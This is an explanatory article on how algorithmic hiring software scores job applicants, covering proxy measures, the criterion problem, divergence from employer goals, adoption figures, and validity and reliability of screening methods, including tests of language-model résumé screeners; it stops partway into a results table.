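# Proxy measures and divergence from employer goals in algorithmic hiring

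## How employers score job applicants

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, score, rank or reject job applicants. Job boards such as Monster.com put vacancies online in the 1990s, which made applying easy. Employers then bought software to organise the growing number of applications, and later to evaluate them (Rieke and Bogen, *Help Wanted*, 2018). When that report came out, a typical American employer needed six weeks and about $4,000 to fill a position, and most wanted to cut both. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a posting now draws more than 100 candidates on average.

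The software produces a screening score, which is a number, rank or pass/fail mark for one applicant and one job. Vendors, the companies that build the software and sell it to employers, call some of these numbers match scores. Employers want the score to track job fit, meaning how well the applicant would serve their aims once in the job. Much of the research on screening scores concerns discrimination. Whether the scores serve the employer is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because nobody can observe job fit when the software computes the score.

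Suppose a firm has 100 customer support jobs to fill and receives 1,000 applications. Software scores every résumé and, in the simplest case, the firm hires the 100 applicants with the highest scores. The firm wants people who will be resolving customers' problems a year later. It can't measure that yet, so it uses a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly. Examples include years of earlier support work and the wording of a résumé. A recruiter who reads all 1,000 résumés by hand also relies on proxies, for the same reason. Scoring methods differ in which proxies they use and in how closely their scores track job fit (their validity).

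### From vacancy to offer

Hiring is a series of small decisions. Rieke and Bogen observed that software rarely decides who gets the job but often automates rejections, mostly early in the process. Before anyone applies, the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, decides what the job requires, and a recruiter turns those requirements into a posting. Old requirements tend to carry over into new postings. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. For jobs below degree level, 72% said that they reused the existing posting or changed it only slightly. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters for *Resume-ing Control* and found that some now have a language model draft the posting, the interview questions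 and the marking scheme. The posting affects scoring because several kinds of score compare the applicant with it.

Job platforms then use algorithms to recommend openings to job seekers, and LinkedIn, Monster and ZipRecruiter also use them to recommend candidates to employers, as Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* describes. The firm's 1,000 applicants are therefore already a selection from the people who could do the work.

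The applicant then uploads a résumé and fills in a form. For hourly jobs, the form can be the harder part. Upturn, a research group that sent test applications to large hourly employers for *Essential Work*, called such forms "daunting and inscrutable". The vendor's software then parses the résumé, sorting job titles, dates, skills and qualifications into separate fields. A score that uses those fields can include only what the parser found. In *JobMatchAI*, Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) describe a matching system whose parser found only 12% of the skills that were there, though 94% of the skills it listed were correct. They had set it up cautiously because they feared that false skills would spoil the results. When they let it list more skills, it made more errors, but the top of the ranking improved slightly.

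Knockout questions also come early. One wrong answer, such as having no driving licence or no right to work in the country, ends the application. The recruiter or hiring manager chooses the questions, and the software applies them. Employers can set similar filters on résumés. Among the employers in Fuller and colleagues' survey that filtered or ranked applicants by software, 48% screened out applicants below degree level for an employment gap of more than six months. Such a filter cannot distinguish a gap caused by a difficult pregnancy from one caused by a lack of interest in working, and the recruiter never sees the application. In the same study, 78% of business leaders estimated that filtering removed at least half of the candidates for jobs at this level.

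The software ranks the remaining applicants, and the recruiter starts reading from the top. Some employers add tests at this point, usually designed by a vendor. Fabris and colleagues list questionnaires about personality or experience, games that estimate particular competencies, and recorded interviews in which applicants answer set questions on camera. Software that scores the recordings may use facial expression, sentence length and tone of voice. Some of the games give higher scores to applicants who play more like current employees.

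Recruiters, then hiring managers, choose among the remaining applicants. How much they review varies. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" pass along the 15% of applicants whom an automated agent had approved, and another saw no need to double-check whom her filter had removed. Both accounts are consistent with what Rieke and Bogen call automation bias, the habit of giving too much weight to what appears on a screen. Surati and colleagues sought out recruiters who already used generative AI, so the interviews show that review can be this limited, but not how often it is.

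### Four ways of computing a score

The simplest method is a set of fixed rules and keywords. For the support jobs, a recruiter might require a secondary-school diploma and award ten points each for "customer service", "ticketing" and "complaints". The software checks for the diploma, searches the text for the three terms and adds up the points, so a résumé with two of them gets 20. Better keyword search gives rare words more weight than common ones and corrects for the length of the document. Whoever wrote the rules can see exactly why an applicant got 20, but the software can miss relevant experience described in other words. Vyas and colleagues give the example of "container orchestration", which a plain keyword search will not connect with Kubernetes, a widely used tool for that task. A support applicant who wrote "help desk" throughout could lose points in the same way.

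A model trained on past outcomes replaces the recruiter's points with weights that come out of data. The vendor or the employer collects records of earlier applicants or employees and attaches a label to each one. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Brookings offers quick promotion or good feedback from the employer as labels for a successful match, and early departure as a label for a failed one. Suppose the support firm uses "stayed a year". The training procedure begins with arbitrary weights, computes a prediction for each past employee, compares it with what happened and adjusts the weights to shrink the error, many times over. In one of the simplest such models, logistic regression, the score is

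p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a fact from the résumé, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Let b be −1, with a weight of 0.5 for each year of support work and 0.8 for having held the last job for more than two years. An applicant with two years of support work and a long last job then has −1 + 1 + 0.8 = 0.8 in the brackets after b and the weights are added up, and a score of 0.69. If the model is well calibrated, about 69% of past employees with that score stayed a year.

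Both the model's inputs and its target are proxies. The facts on the résumé stand in for the applicant's abilities, and the label, staying for a year, stands in for what the firm wants, which is resolved problems. Employers like to use length of stay because it is easy to count, and Fabris and colleagues note that it is a key prediction target for applicant-screening software. The model's weights reflect only past correlations. Rieke and Bogen cite a résumé-screening company whose model identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as two strong signals of success.

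Similarity scoring needs no record of past outcomes at the firm. A neural network converts the résumé into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding, and does the same for the job description. Its developers have trained it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (r · j) / (|r| |j|)

Cosine similarity compares a résumé and a job description after each has been converted into a list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Vyas and colleagues' system uses lists of 384 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the résumé is (3, 4) and the job description is (4, 3), the products add up to 24, each list has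 length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. This method can place "help desk" near "customer support", which a keyword rule cannot do unless somebody has listed the synonym. But it measures how similar the two documents are, so a résumé that repeated the job description word for word would score close to 1 no matter who sent it.

Working systems often combine methods. In JobMatchAI, the match score is a weighted sum of six factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and text similarity is one of them. The weights below are the system's defaults, and the factor scores are for an invented applicant to a support job.

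| Factor | Weight | Factor score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in common with the job | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 |
| Level of experience | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Location | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Salary expectation | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Text similarity | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Company preference | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Match score | 1.00 | | 0.805 |

An applicant who moved to the firm's own city could raise their score by up to 0.075, to 0.88. Vyas and colleagues chose these weights by hand and let users change them with sliders. This makes it easy to see how much each part adds to the score, but the weights are not based on any data about how people later performed.

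The newest method is to give a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the résumé and the job description and ask it for a rating. One of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed asks ChatGPT for a percentage match and regards the answer as "a helpful tip". The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, given the conversation so far, and the program selects from the likely ones. If the answer is 82%, then "82" was a likely continuation of that text. Some models write out pages of reasoning first, and the number then depends on that reasoning as well. A general-purpose model has been trained on a great deal of text about jobs and careers, and can interpret a résumé that a keyword rule could not handle. But the 82 does not come from a fixed table of weights or from a model fitted to the firm's own past hires, and a second request may produce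 a different figure.

Recruiters can also ask a language model which of two applicants is better. Comparing every pair among 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 questions, so a tool that ranks people this way usually compares only a fraction of the pairs and works out the order from the results.

### How many employers use these tools

Articles about hiring often say that around 90% of employers screen applications automatically. A common source is the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), an opinion article that promotes one vendor's AI interviewer. It says that more than 90% of employers filter or rank applications automatically and that about 88% of companies use AI for initial screening, but it gives no source for either figure.

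The 90% figure probably comes from *Hidden Workers*, by Fuller and colleagues, which reported that more than 90% of employers surveyed used a recruitment management system to filter or rank candidates. Only 63% of those employers had such a system, so the precise figures, 94% for jobs below degree level and 92% for jobs above it, must be shares of that 63%, or roughly 59% and 58% of all employers surveyed. The survey dates from early 2020, excluded firms with fewer than 50 employees and counted any automatic filter, with or without AI. *Hidden Workers* also gives 88% as the share of employers who believed that their process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs. The article seems to have misreported this finding, though that is a guess because it cites no source.

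Better figures for 2025 and 2026 are much lower. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of their organisations, 39% used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Recruiting uses include writing job postings as well as résumé screening and candidate matching, as SHRM (2026) noted in a later summary, so fewer than 27% use AI to score applicants. However, some respondents may not count knockout questions or keyword filters as AI.

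Official statistics make the 90% figure look even less plausible as a claim about AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI for any purpose from December 2025 to May 2026. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyze about 117,000 responses to the same survey, though only around 10% of the businesses contacted replied. They found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure better reflects what applicants are likely to meet, since large firms do more of the hiring. Even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, use reached only 50% to 60%. All of these figures may be too low, because some respondents may not know that software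 they bought contains AI, but hardly by enough to reach 90%.

Surveys by vendors report higher rates of AI use. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), from a vendor of recorded interviews and assessments, reports that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily. A reasonable estimate is that about a quarter of American organisations with HR staff use AI somewhere in recruiting, that considerably more of the largest ones do, and that simple automatic filters are more common than AI. Few of these employers are likely to have good evidence of what they gain from AI, because 56% of HR professionals in SHRM's survey said that their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

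## What employers want, and what counts as divergence from it

Whether a screening score serves an employer depends on what the employer wants from the person it hires. Personnel psychologists call the difficulty of defining this the criterion problem. A criterion is the standard of job success against which they judge a selection method, and they usually have no further standard against which to judge the criterion. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, explains that the field was slow to address the problem. In the early twentieth century, employers had such high accident rates and staff turnover that nobody needed to ask what a test should predict. Psychologists ran hundreds of studies of tests before they noticed, around mid-century, that much less care had gone into the outcomes. Gottfredson points out that a test may predict its outcome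 very well and still do the organisation little good if the outcome is the wrong one.

### The criterion problem

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike gave the name "ultimate criterion" to the complete final goal of selecting or training people for a kind of work. The ultimate criterion is an abstraction, and the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) treats it as a reminder that any practical measure only approximates what the organisation cares about. The actual criterion is whatever somebody records. That record can leave out something that matters in the job (criterion deficiency) or include something that doesn't belong there (criterion contamination).

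For the support firm, the ultimate criterion would cover everything it cares about over a worker's whole employment, including the problems the worker resolves, the customers who renew as a result, the mistakes colleagues have to clean up, and the cost of wages and training. The firm's actual criterion is "stayed a year", which is deficient because someone can stay a year without resolving many problems. It is also contaminated. A worker promoted out of support after eight months counts as a failure if the file shows only that the post fell vacant, and a weak worker counts as a success if the manager kept them to avoid finding a replacement.

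Some contamination does little damage. The National Research Council explains that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the facts used for prediction. Suppose the firm once closed its northern office. In its records, living in the north then predicts leaving, and a model trained on them will score northern applicants lower for a reason that no longer exists. If the firm had cut the same number of jobs by lottery, nothing on a résumé could have predicted who would go, and the cuts would have added only random noise to the records.

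Knowing an employee's test score can also distort a supervisor's rating. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the American society of industrial and organisational psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who rates someone's decision-making after learning that the person got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating may then reflect the test score as much as the decisions. An employer that shows managers the match scores of new hires, and later checks the software against those managers' ratings, should expect some agreement even if the software can't predict job performance.

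Deficiency does the most harm when the criterion leaves out a part of the job that is related to the predictors. A study of Marine Corps riflemen, reported by the National Research Council, compared a general aptitude score with performance on separate infantry tasks. The correlation was 0.51 for land navigation but only 0.13 for live rifle fire and 0.02 for hand grenades, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The same test would look good or nearly useless depending on which tasks the criterion covered.

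In the support firm, deficiency could reverse the ranking. Suppose that strong problem-solvers get better offers elsewhere, so that 50 of every 100 last the year, compared with 70 of every 100 weaker ones. A strong solver resolves 20 problems a day and a weaker one resolves 10. After a year, the 50 remaining strong solvers resolve 1,000 problems a day and the 70 weaker ones resolve 700. But if the résumé shows which group an applicant belongs to, a well-calibrated model of staying gives the strong solver 0.50 and the weaker one 0.70. More data would only make those figures more precise, and checking the model against the firm's own records would not expose the mistake. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns, an algorithm can pass an evaluation that relies on a proxy outcome if it predicts the proxy accurately, even if it predicts the real target badly.

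Even with better records, the firm would still have to decide what it values. Gottfredson lists some of the choices, such as whether to count people's best work or their typical work, and whether to count average performance, consistency or the share of work below an acceptable level. A worker who resolves 15 problems every day has the same average as one who alternates between 25 and 5, but some firms would much prefer the steady worker.

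### Whose goals count

People inside the same firm may make these choices differently. The manager of the support team may want someone who needs little training and will take the night shift. The personnel department may want to fill the vacancy quickly and keep a record it can defend, while the owners want customers to renew. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models this split mathematically, with algorithms that can learn to predict either hiring managers' evaluations or actual job performance. Under the model, if two algorithms predict performance equally well, a firm that wants a more diverse staff should choose the one that agrees less with its managers, though few managers would ask for that.

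The software's developers also have some influence. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), in *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, followed developers at a large international organisation for two years as they built a hiring system. The developers had planned to exclude the hiring experts' judgement, but ended up alternating between excluding and including it.

Even the owners' claim to have the last word is disputed. Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, contrast Milton Friedman's shareholder theory with stakeholder theory. Under Friedman's theory, executives owe it to shareholders to run the firm as the shareholders wish, usually for profit, while stakeholder theory holds that the firm also has obligations to employees, customers and others it affects. Almost 200 chief executives signed a statement in line with stakeholder theory in 2019,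 though Fritts and Cabrera suspect that some of this is lip service. But the law limits how an employer may pursue its goals, and even under Friedman's theory executives must stay within society's basic rules.

A score can therefore serve the support manager and work against the owners. When the people involved broadly agree, it is reasonable to speak of the employer's goal. Otherwise, anyone who claims divergence has to specify whose goal they mean.

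### Stated, revealed and informed goals

A job posting is the easiest place to look for an employer's goal, but a score that finds people who meet the stated requirements may not serve that goal. *Decision Traces* (2026) linked hiring records to later outcomes for insurance agents and found that the keywords used to screen for experience were "anti-predictive", meaning that agents who matched them tended to have worse outcomes. An employer that learned this would presumably drop the keywords, because they were a mistaken guess about how to reach its goal. The same may be true of the filters on employment gaps that Fuller and colleagues described. Personnel psychologists try to avoid such guesses through job analysis, a study of the work itself, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) insists must come before any attempt at prediction.

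Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. In hiring, that would make the employer's goal whatever its past decisions have favoured. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested a charitable version of this idea, in which recruiters pass over candidates likely to get an offer in order to find others who would do the job better. If they succeeded, a score modelled on the recruiters' own choices should predict performance better than the machine-learning scores. The paper compared the scores with mid-year ratings and promotions and found no evidence that it did. The data were limited, because only people who got the job had ratings, and those ratings had just three levels. Even so, a firm that cares about performance can't assume that its recruiters' choices reveal that goal.

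A third account takes the goal to be what the employer would choose if it knew the relevant facts, including how each applicant would turn out, which philosophers call an informed preference. This explains how both a posting and a habit can be mistaken, but it works less well for employers that have not made up their minds. *In the Midst of Hiring* (Cohen and Mahabadi, 2022) found that start-ups added and removed tasks while they were hiring, and sometimes abandoned or replaced the job. The sample was 51 firms with at most 30 workers, according to *Why the job you apply for might not be the one you get* in Calgary's Business. Inexperienced managers and lax practice did not explain the changes, according to a University of Alberta summary of the paper. The researchers recounted in HR Law Canada that one firm changed a sales job after applications had come in and offered an applicant for the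 sales manager's post a job generating leads instead. With different applicants, the firm might have settled on another job, and that choice could have been just as well informed.

Informed preferences also cannot be observed directly, so a vendor can always claim that its score reflects what the employer would want if it were better informed. Still, the definition of divergence has to rely on informed preferences, because only this account of the three allows an employer to be wrong about both its requirements and its past choices. Divergence is a systematic gap between the applicants who score well and those the employer would favour if it knew the relevant facts. That gap has no definite size where the employer's preferences are unsettled.

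### Error, unfairness and harm

"Systematic" means that the score is consistently too high or too low for a recognisable kind of applicant, as it was too low for the strong problem-solvers. Random error has no consistent direction. Suppose a clerk miscodes 10% of the support firm's records at random, swapping stayers and leavers. A group in which 70% stayed will then show a rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, while a group in which 50% stayed will still show 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the first group still ranks higher. Gottfredson makes the same argument about tests, that with enough data an unreliable criterion leads to the same selection of people as a reliable one, provided both measure the same kind of performance. Textbook definitions of contamination, such as the one in Texas Wesleyan University's *Terms to Remember*, include random error as well as systematic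 bias, but with enough records only the systematic bias produces divergence.

Unfairness is a separate question because one can establish it without knowing who would do the job well. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that, under American employment law, evidence of adverse impact, such as a much lower pass rate for one group, can be enough to start a discrimination investigation without any evidence about job fit.

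Harm to applicants is also distinct from divergence from the employer's goals. Rejection hurts applicants whether or not the employer was right to reject them, and an applicant advanced by mistake may be pleased. Applicants also care about things other than accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between hypothetical screening systems. They concluded that job seekers value procedures such as an appeal for their own sake, so an employer can't make up for leaving them out by improving the system's performance.

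Whether a hiring score diverges from an employer's goal can depend on why the employer prefers certain candidates. Bhargava and Assadi (2023), in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, cite a 2012 study by Rivera, who found that elite professional firms often looked for people whose leisure pursuits and experiences were similar to those of their staff. If a firm's partners want such people because they expect them to work better, a score that favours similar people diverges from the partners' goal if that expectation is false. If the partners simply enjoy such company, and would still want it after seeing evidence about performance, the score does not diverge from their goal, though it may have other faults. Employers may find it hard to tell which of these reasons is theirs. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) observes that "fit" with an organisation is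 a standard that leaves employers a great deal of discretion.

Using a score can also serve the firm and break the law. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical employer whose model predicts how much profit each candidate would add. The model recommends 60 men and 40 women when it includes undergraduate major, which correlates with sex, and 50 of each when it doesn't. The average predicted profit is $200,000 per candidate either way, so removing the variable, as the article's rule against proxies requires, costs the employer nothing. If the example were changed so that including the major added $5,000 per candidate but was illegal, the score still wouldn't diverge from the goal of profit before legal costs, but it would diverge from the goals of an employer that also wants to obey the law or stay out of court.

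A lottery among the support firm's 1,000 applicants would be fair in the sense that everyone would have the same chance, but it would predict nothing. It would not diverge from the firm's goals, because it favours nobody, and the firm would hire roughly average applicants. A score can therefore pass a check for group differences and show no divergence, yet be useless for choosing applicants.

Divergence is harder to define when nobody can say what success in a job is. In Gottfredson's example of combat, performance is mainly hard to measure, and military psychologists use a substitute measure. But an employer hiring a head of strategy may be unable to say what success would look like. The commentator Rinesi argues that most companies have rather bad models of work performance, particularly for strategic and intellectual work. If an employer could not tell whether an appointment had succeeded,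 even afterwards and with all the facts, a score would have nothing to diverge from. Most boards, however, would at least recognise a disastrous appointment. One could then say that a score diverges if it keeps favouring people who turn out to be disasters, and leave open how everyone else should be ranked.

### Objections to treating fit as something to predict

Bhargava and Assadi argue that the usual view of hiring as an attempt to predict performance and fit leaves out part of hiring's value. They grant for the sake of argument that interviewers predict badly and that algorithms do better. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of why people want to make choices themselves. Choosing can have instrumental value, since a car buyer who picks the colour is more likely to get one they like. It can have representative value because a choice expresses the person who makes it. A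 gift for a partner means something because the giver chose it, even if the partner would have chosen better. Choosing can also have symbolic value as a sign of a person's standing. An adult would find it demeaning to have a sleep specialist set their bedtime, however good the schedule. Bhargava and Assadi conclude that people who let software choose their colleagues may lose representative and symbolic value even if the software predicts perfectly.

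They accept several limits to this argument. Many employees never have a say in hiring, so how much symbolic value is at stake depends on what people in that workplace expect. Deferring to an outside head-hunter sacrifices the same values. Accurate selection may also matter more than these values when the job is flying an airliner. They suggest a compromise in which an algorithm does the initial screening and a member of the organisation makes the final decision, which is roughly how many employers already use screening scores. But this preserves only part of the choice, because the person who decides may never see the applicants the software removed.

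A more basic reply is that representative and symbolic value come from the act of choosing, whichever applicant the manager chooses. They give no reason to rank one applicant above another, so a score that leaves them out does not diverge from the employer's goals. They do give an employer a reason to rely less on the score, even if it is accurate.

Another objection is that there is no fixed quantity to predict. Psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological attributes, generally assumes that a person has a true level of each attribute, that this level is stable across times and settings, that a number can express it, and that variation between measurements is error. These assumptions suit the ability to lift a given weight, but they suit teamwork less well. One support worker shows teamwork by covering a colleague's shift, and another by leaving notes so clear that the next person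 doesn't need to ask questions. A team may prize one habit and barely notice the other. On this view, applicant and employer have to work out together what the applicant's experience means for the job. They can ask each other what they mean in a conversation, but an applicant answering recorded questions can't, and the resulting "teamwork" score may come to mean only what the test measures.

Viswesvaran and Ones point out in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* that different dimensions of job performance correlate positively, which suggests a general factor underlying them all. Raters' tendency to let one overall impression colour every rating does not fully explain this factor, though researchers disagree about what it is. The finding gives some support to treating performance as a single quantity, but it does not show that someone who does well in one team would do well in another.

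But the support firm only needs to know how an applicant would do in its own team, and it can try to forecast that without a measure of teamwork that holds everywhere. Talking to applicants doesn't guarantee understanding them either. Bhargava and Assadi cite evidence that interviewers may use even structured interviews, with set questions and marking schemes, to confirm what they already thought.

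The objection is strongest when the conversation changes the job, as it did in some of Cohen and Mahabadi's start-ups. A score computed from the original posting then rates applicants for the old version of the job. This could matter a great deal for the first marketing hire at a ten-person firm, but it is unlikely to matter much for 100 support jobs with the same duties.

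## How closely a score tracks job fit

An employer with 100 people in the same job can check a screening score against how those people perform. Personnel psychologists usually express the result, the score's validity, as a correlation. They first express each person's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely values are spread. They do the same for performance, multiply the two figures for each person and take the mean of the products:

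r = mean of (z_score × z_performance)

Suppose the support firm's 1,000 applicants would resolve an average of 15 problems a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The 100 applicants with the highest scores are then about 1.75 standard deviations above the average score, and their expected performance is r × 1.75 standard deviations above average. With a validity of 0.4, that is 3.5 extra problems, so the new staff would average 18.5 a day. Staff hired by lottery would average 15, and staff hired using a score with a validity of 1 would average nearly 24.

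The same score can be well worth having for the employer and still make many mistakes about individuals. On these assumptions, only about 27 of the 100 best workers in the pool would be among the 100 hires, and the other 73 would be wrongly rejected. If the firm compared two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score would be the better worker about 63% of the time.

### Seeing only the people who got the job

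The firm never learns how the 900 rejected applicants would have performed. It can calculate r only for its 100 hires, all of whom scored highly, and the small differences left between their scores count for little beside everything else that affects their work. Psychologists call this range restriction. If u is the standard deviation of scores among the hires divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, the correlation among the hires is

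r_hired = r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is about 0.41, so a score with a validity of 0.4 among all applicants would show a correlation of only 0.18 among the hires. With 100 hires, chance could easily move that figure to anywhere from about zero to 0.36. The firm might well conclude that a useful score was useless. A correlation of 0.18 could also appear by chance when the score has no predictive value.

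Researchers can use the correlation between score and performance among hires to estimate the correlation among all applicants if they know u, the standard deviation of hires' scores divided by that of all applicants' scores. Screening software makes this easier than it used to be because it also records rejected applicants' scores. But the correction assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among rejected applicants, whose performance nobody has observed.

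### What established methods achieve

Psychologists have studied interviews and tests long enough to provide a standard of comparison for software. For over twenty years, the usual reference was Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021; in print 2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of the summary's figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

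Reviewers had mistakenly applied the same large correction for a narrowed range of test scores to two kinds of study. In the first kind, an employer tests applicants, hires on the results and measures performance later. If it hires the top half, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.60 of its original value, and the usual correction raises the observed validity by 67%. In the second kind, researchers test existing employees who were hired some other way, such as by interview. Hiring by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview and test results agree, so the right correction is generally below 10%. About 80% of the studies were of this second kind.

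Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list the old and new estimates side by side in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The table gives a selection of these, and its last column shows the validity that a method should exceed in about 90% of settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
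| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaires weighted by past outcomes | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Of the methods in the table, biographical questionnaires are the most similar to a model trained on past outcomes, because their designers weight each answer by how well it predicted an outcome among earlier workers. They do well, and their worst case is better than any other method's. Years of experience, which software can easily read off a résumé, predict almost nothing, but Vyas and colleagues' JobMatchAI gives level of experience a quarter of the total weight.

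Validity varies widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the validity of structured interviews as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, partly because some employers design them carefully and others take shortcuts. Employers can also combine methods. Across all the combinations of five common methods that Sackett and colleagues examined, from one method alone to all five together, the average validity was 0.47. A screening score that an employer adds to its interviews and tests is therefore useful only if it predicts something that they don't.

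Some critics of the revision maintained that range restriction is often severe among existing employees too. They relied on old data from the U.S. Employment Service. A 1983 analysis of those data had estimated that cognitive test scores vary about 50% more among applicants than among employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that newer data from the same agency, covering about 38,000 people, showed a difference of only 6%.

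Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) raised another objection in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. The revised ranking compares some validities that are corrected for range restriction with others that aren't, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction. This is a fair objection to the order of the ranking, but it doesn't show that the 1998 figures were right. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) published a rebuttal that August, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. The next month, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defended cognitive tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

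Anyone judging software can avoid much of this dispute by comparing only uncorrected figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation between cognitive ability and job performance of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. If a vendor reports an uncorrected correlation of 0.20, its product predicts job performance about as well as cognitive ability tests do, although 0.20 looks poor beside the 0.51 that textbooks used to give.

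The criterion problem weakens all these figures. Most of the studies measure performance by a supervisor's overall rating, and Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may leave out parts of the job. In 2023 they also had no comparable body of evidence on games, recorded interviews and other AI-based methods, though they hoped for one soon.

### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

A score that changes when the same applicant is scored again cannot track job fit very closely. Reliability can be expressed as the correlation between two separate scorings of the same group of applicants. Each score is then the average that the applicant would get over many scorings, plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from real differences between those averages. Random errors have no connection with performance,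 so they only dilute the correlation:

validity of one score = validity of the average score × √reliability

A score's correlation with job performance, or with anything else, cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, because no correlation can be greater than 1.

Suppose the support firm's software gives marks out of 100. The applicants' average scores have a standard deviation of 20, and repeated scores for one applicant vary around that applicant's average with a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so reliability is 400/500, or 0.80, and the maximum validity is √0.80, or 0.89. If the average scores correlate at 0.45 with performance, single scores will correlate at 0.40. The firm could recover most of the loss by scoring every résumé four times and taking the mean, which would cut the error variance to 25 and raise validity to about 0.44.

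The same random error lowers reliability more when applicants are similar, as they often are on a shortlist. If the firm compares only people whose average scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability falls to 100/200, or 0.50, and the ceiling falls to 0.71.

Performance ratings contain random error as well. *When correcting for unreliability… the best estimate is still .52* (2014) takes 0.52 as their reliability, so even a perfect method would correlate with them at only 0.72. Psychologists usually correct for this error, because a supervisor's inconsistency doesn't make a score less useful to the employer. They don't correct for error in the score itself, because the employer has to use the score with its errors.

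High reliability alone is very little evidence that a score tracks job fit. Software that ranked applicants by surname length would produce the same ranking every time, even though surname length has no bearing on how well someone would do the job.

### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Most outsiders who want to test a screening tool have no performance records. They could compare its choices with those of recruiters, but recruiters make mistakes too. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), computer scientists at Princeton, avoided both problems in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They constructed pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better by design, then asked language models to choose between them.

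Castleman and colleagues began with 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, collected from employers' postings on Greenhouse, a recruiting platform. For each job, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. It then made a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and a weaker one by removing one to three requirements. The stronger candidate in a pair has every qualification the other has and at least one more, so any sensible screener should prefer them. The researchers also made equal pairs by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications. They gave the two copies different names, or different awards and memberships, that suggested a particular race and sex.

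The model under test could pick either candidate or abstain. Two fractions summarise its answers:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which it picked the better candidate / all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which it abstained / all equal pairs

Criterion validity here is a share of pairs, so it can't be compared with the correlations in the earlier table. Random guessing would score 0.50. Castleman and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write one set of test résumés each, and the criterion validities in the table below are averages over the two sets. Most models did slightly worse on the résumés that Claude wrote. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

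| Model | Criterion validity, one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
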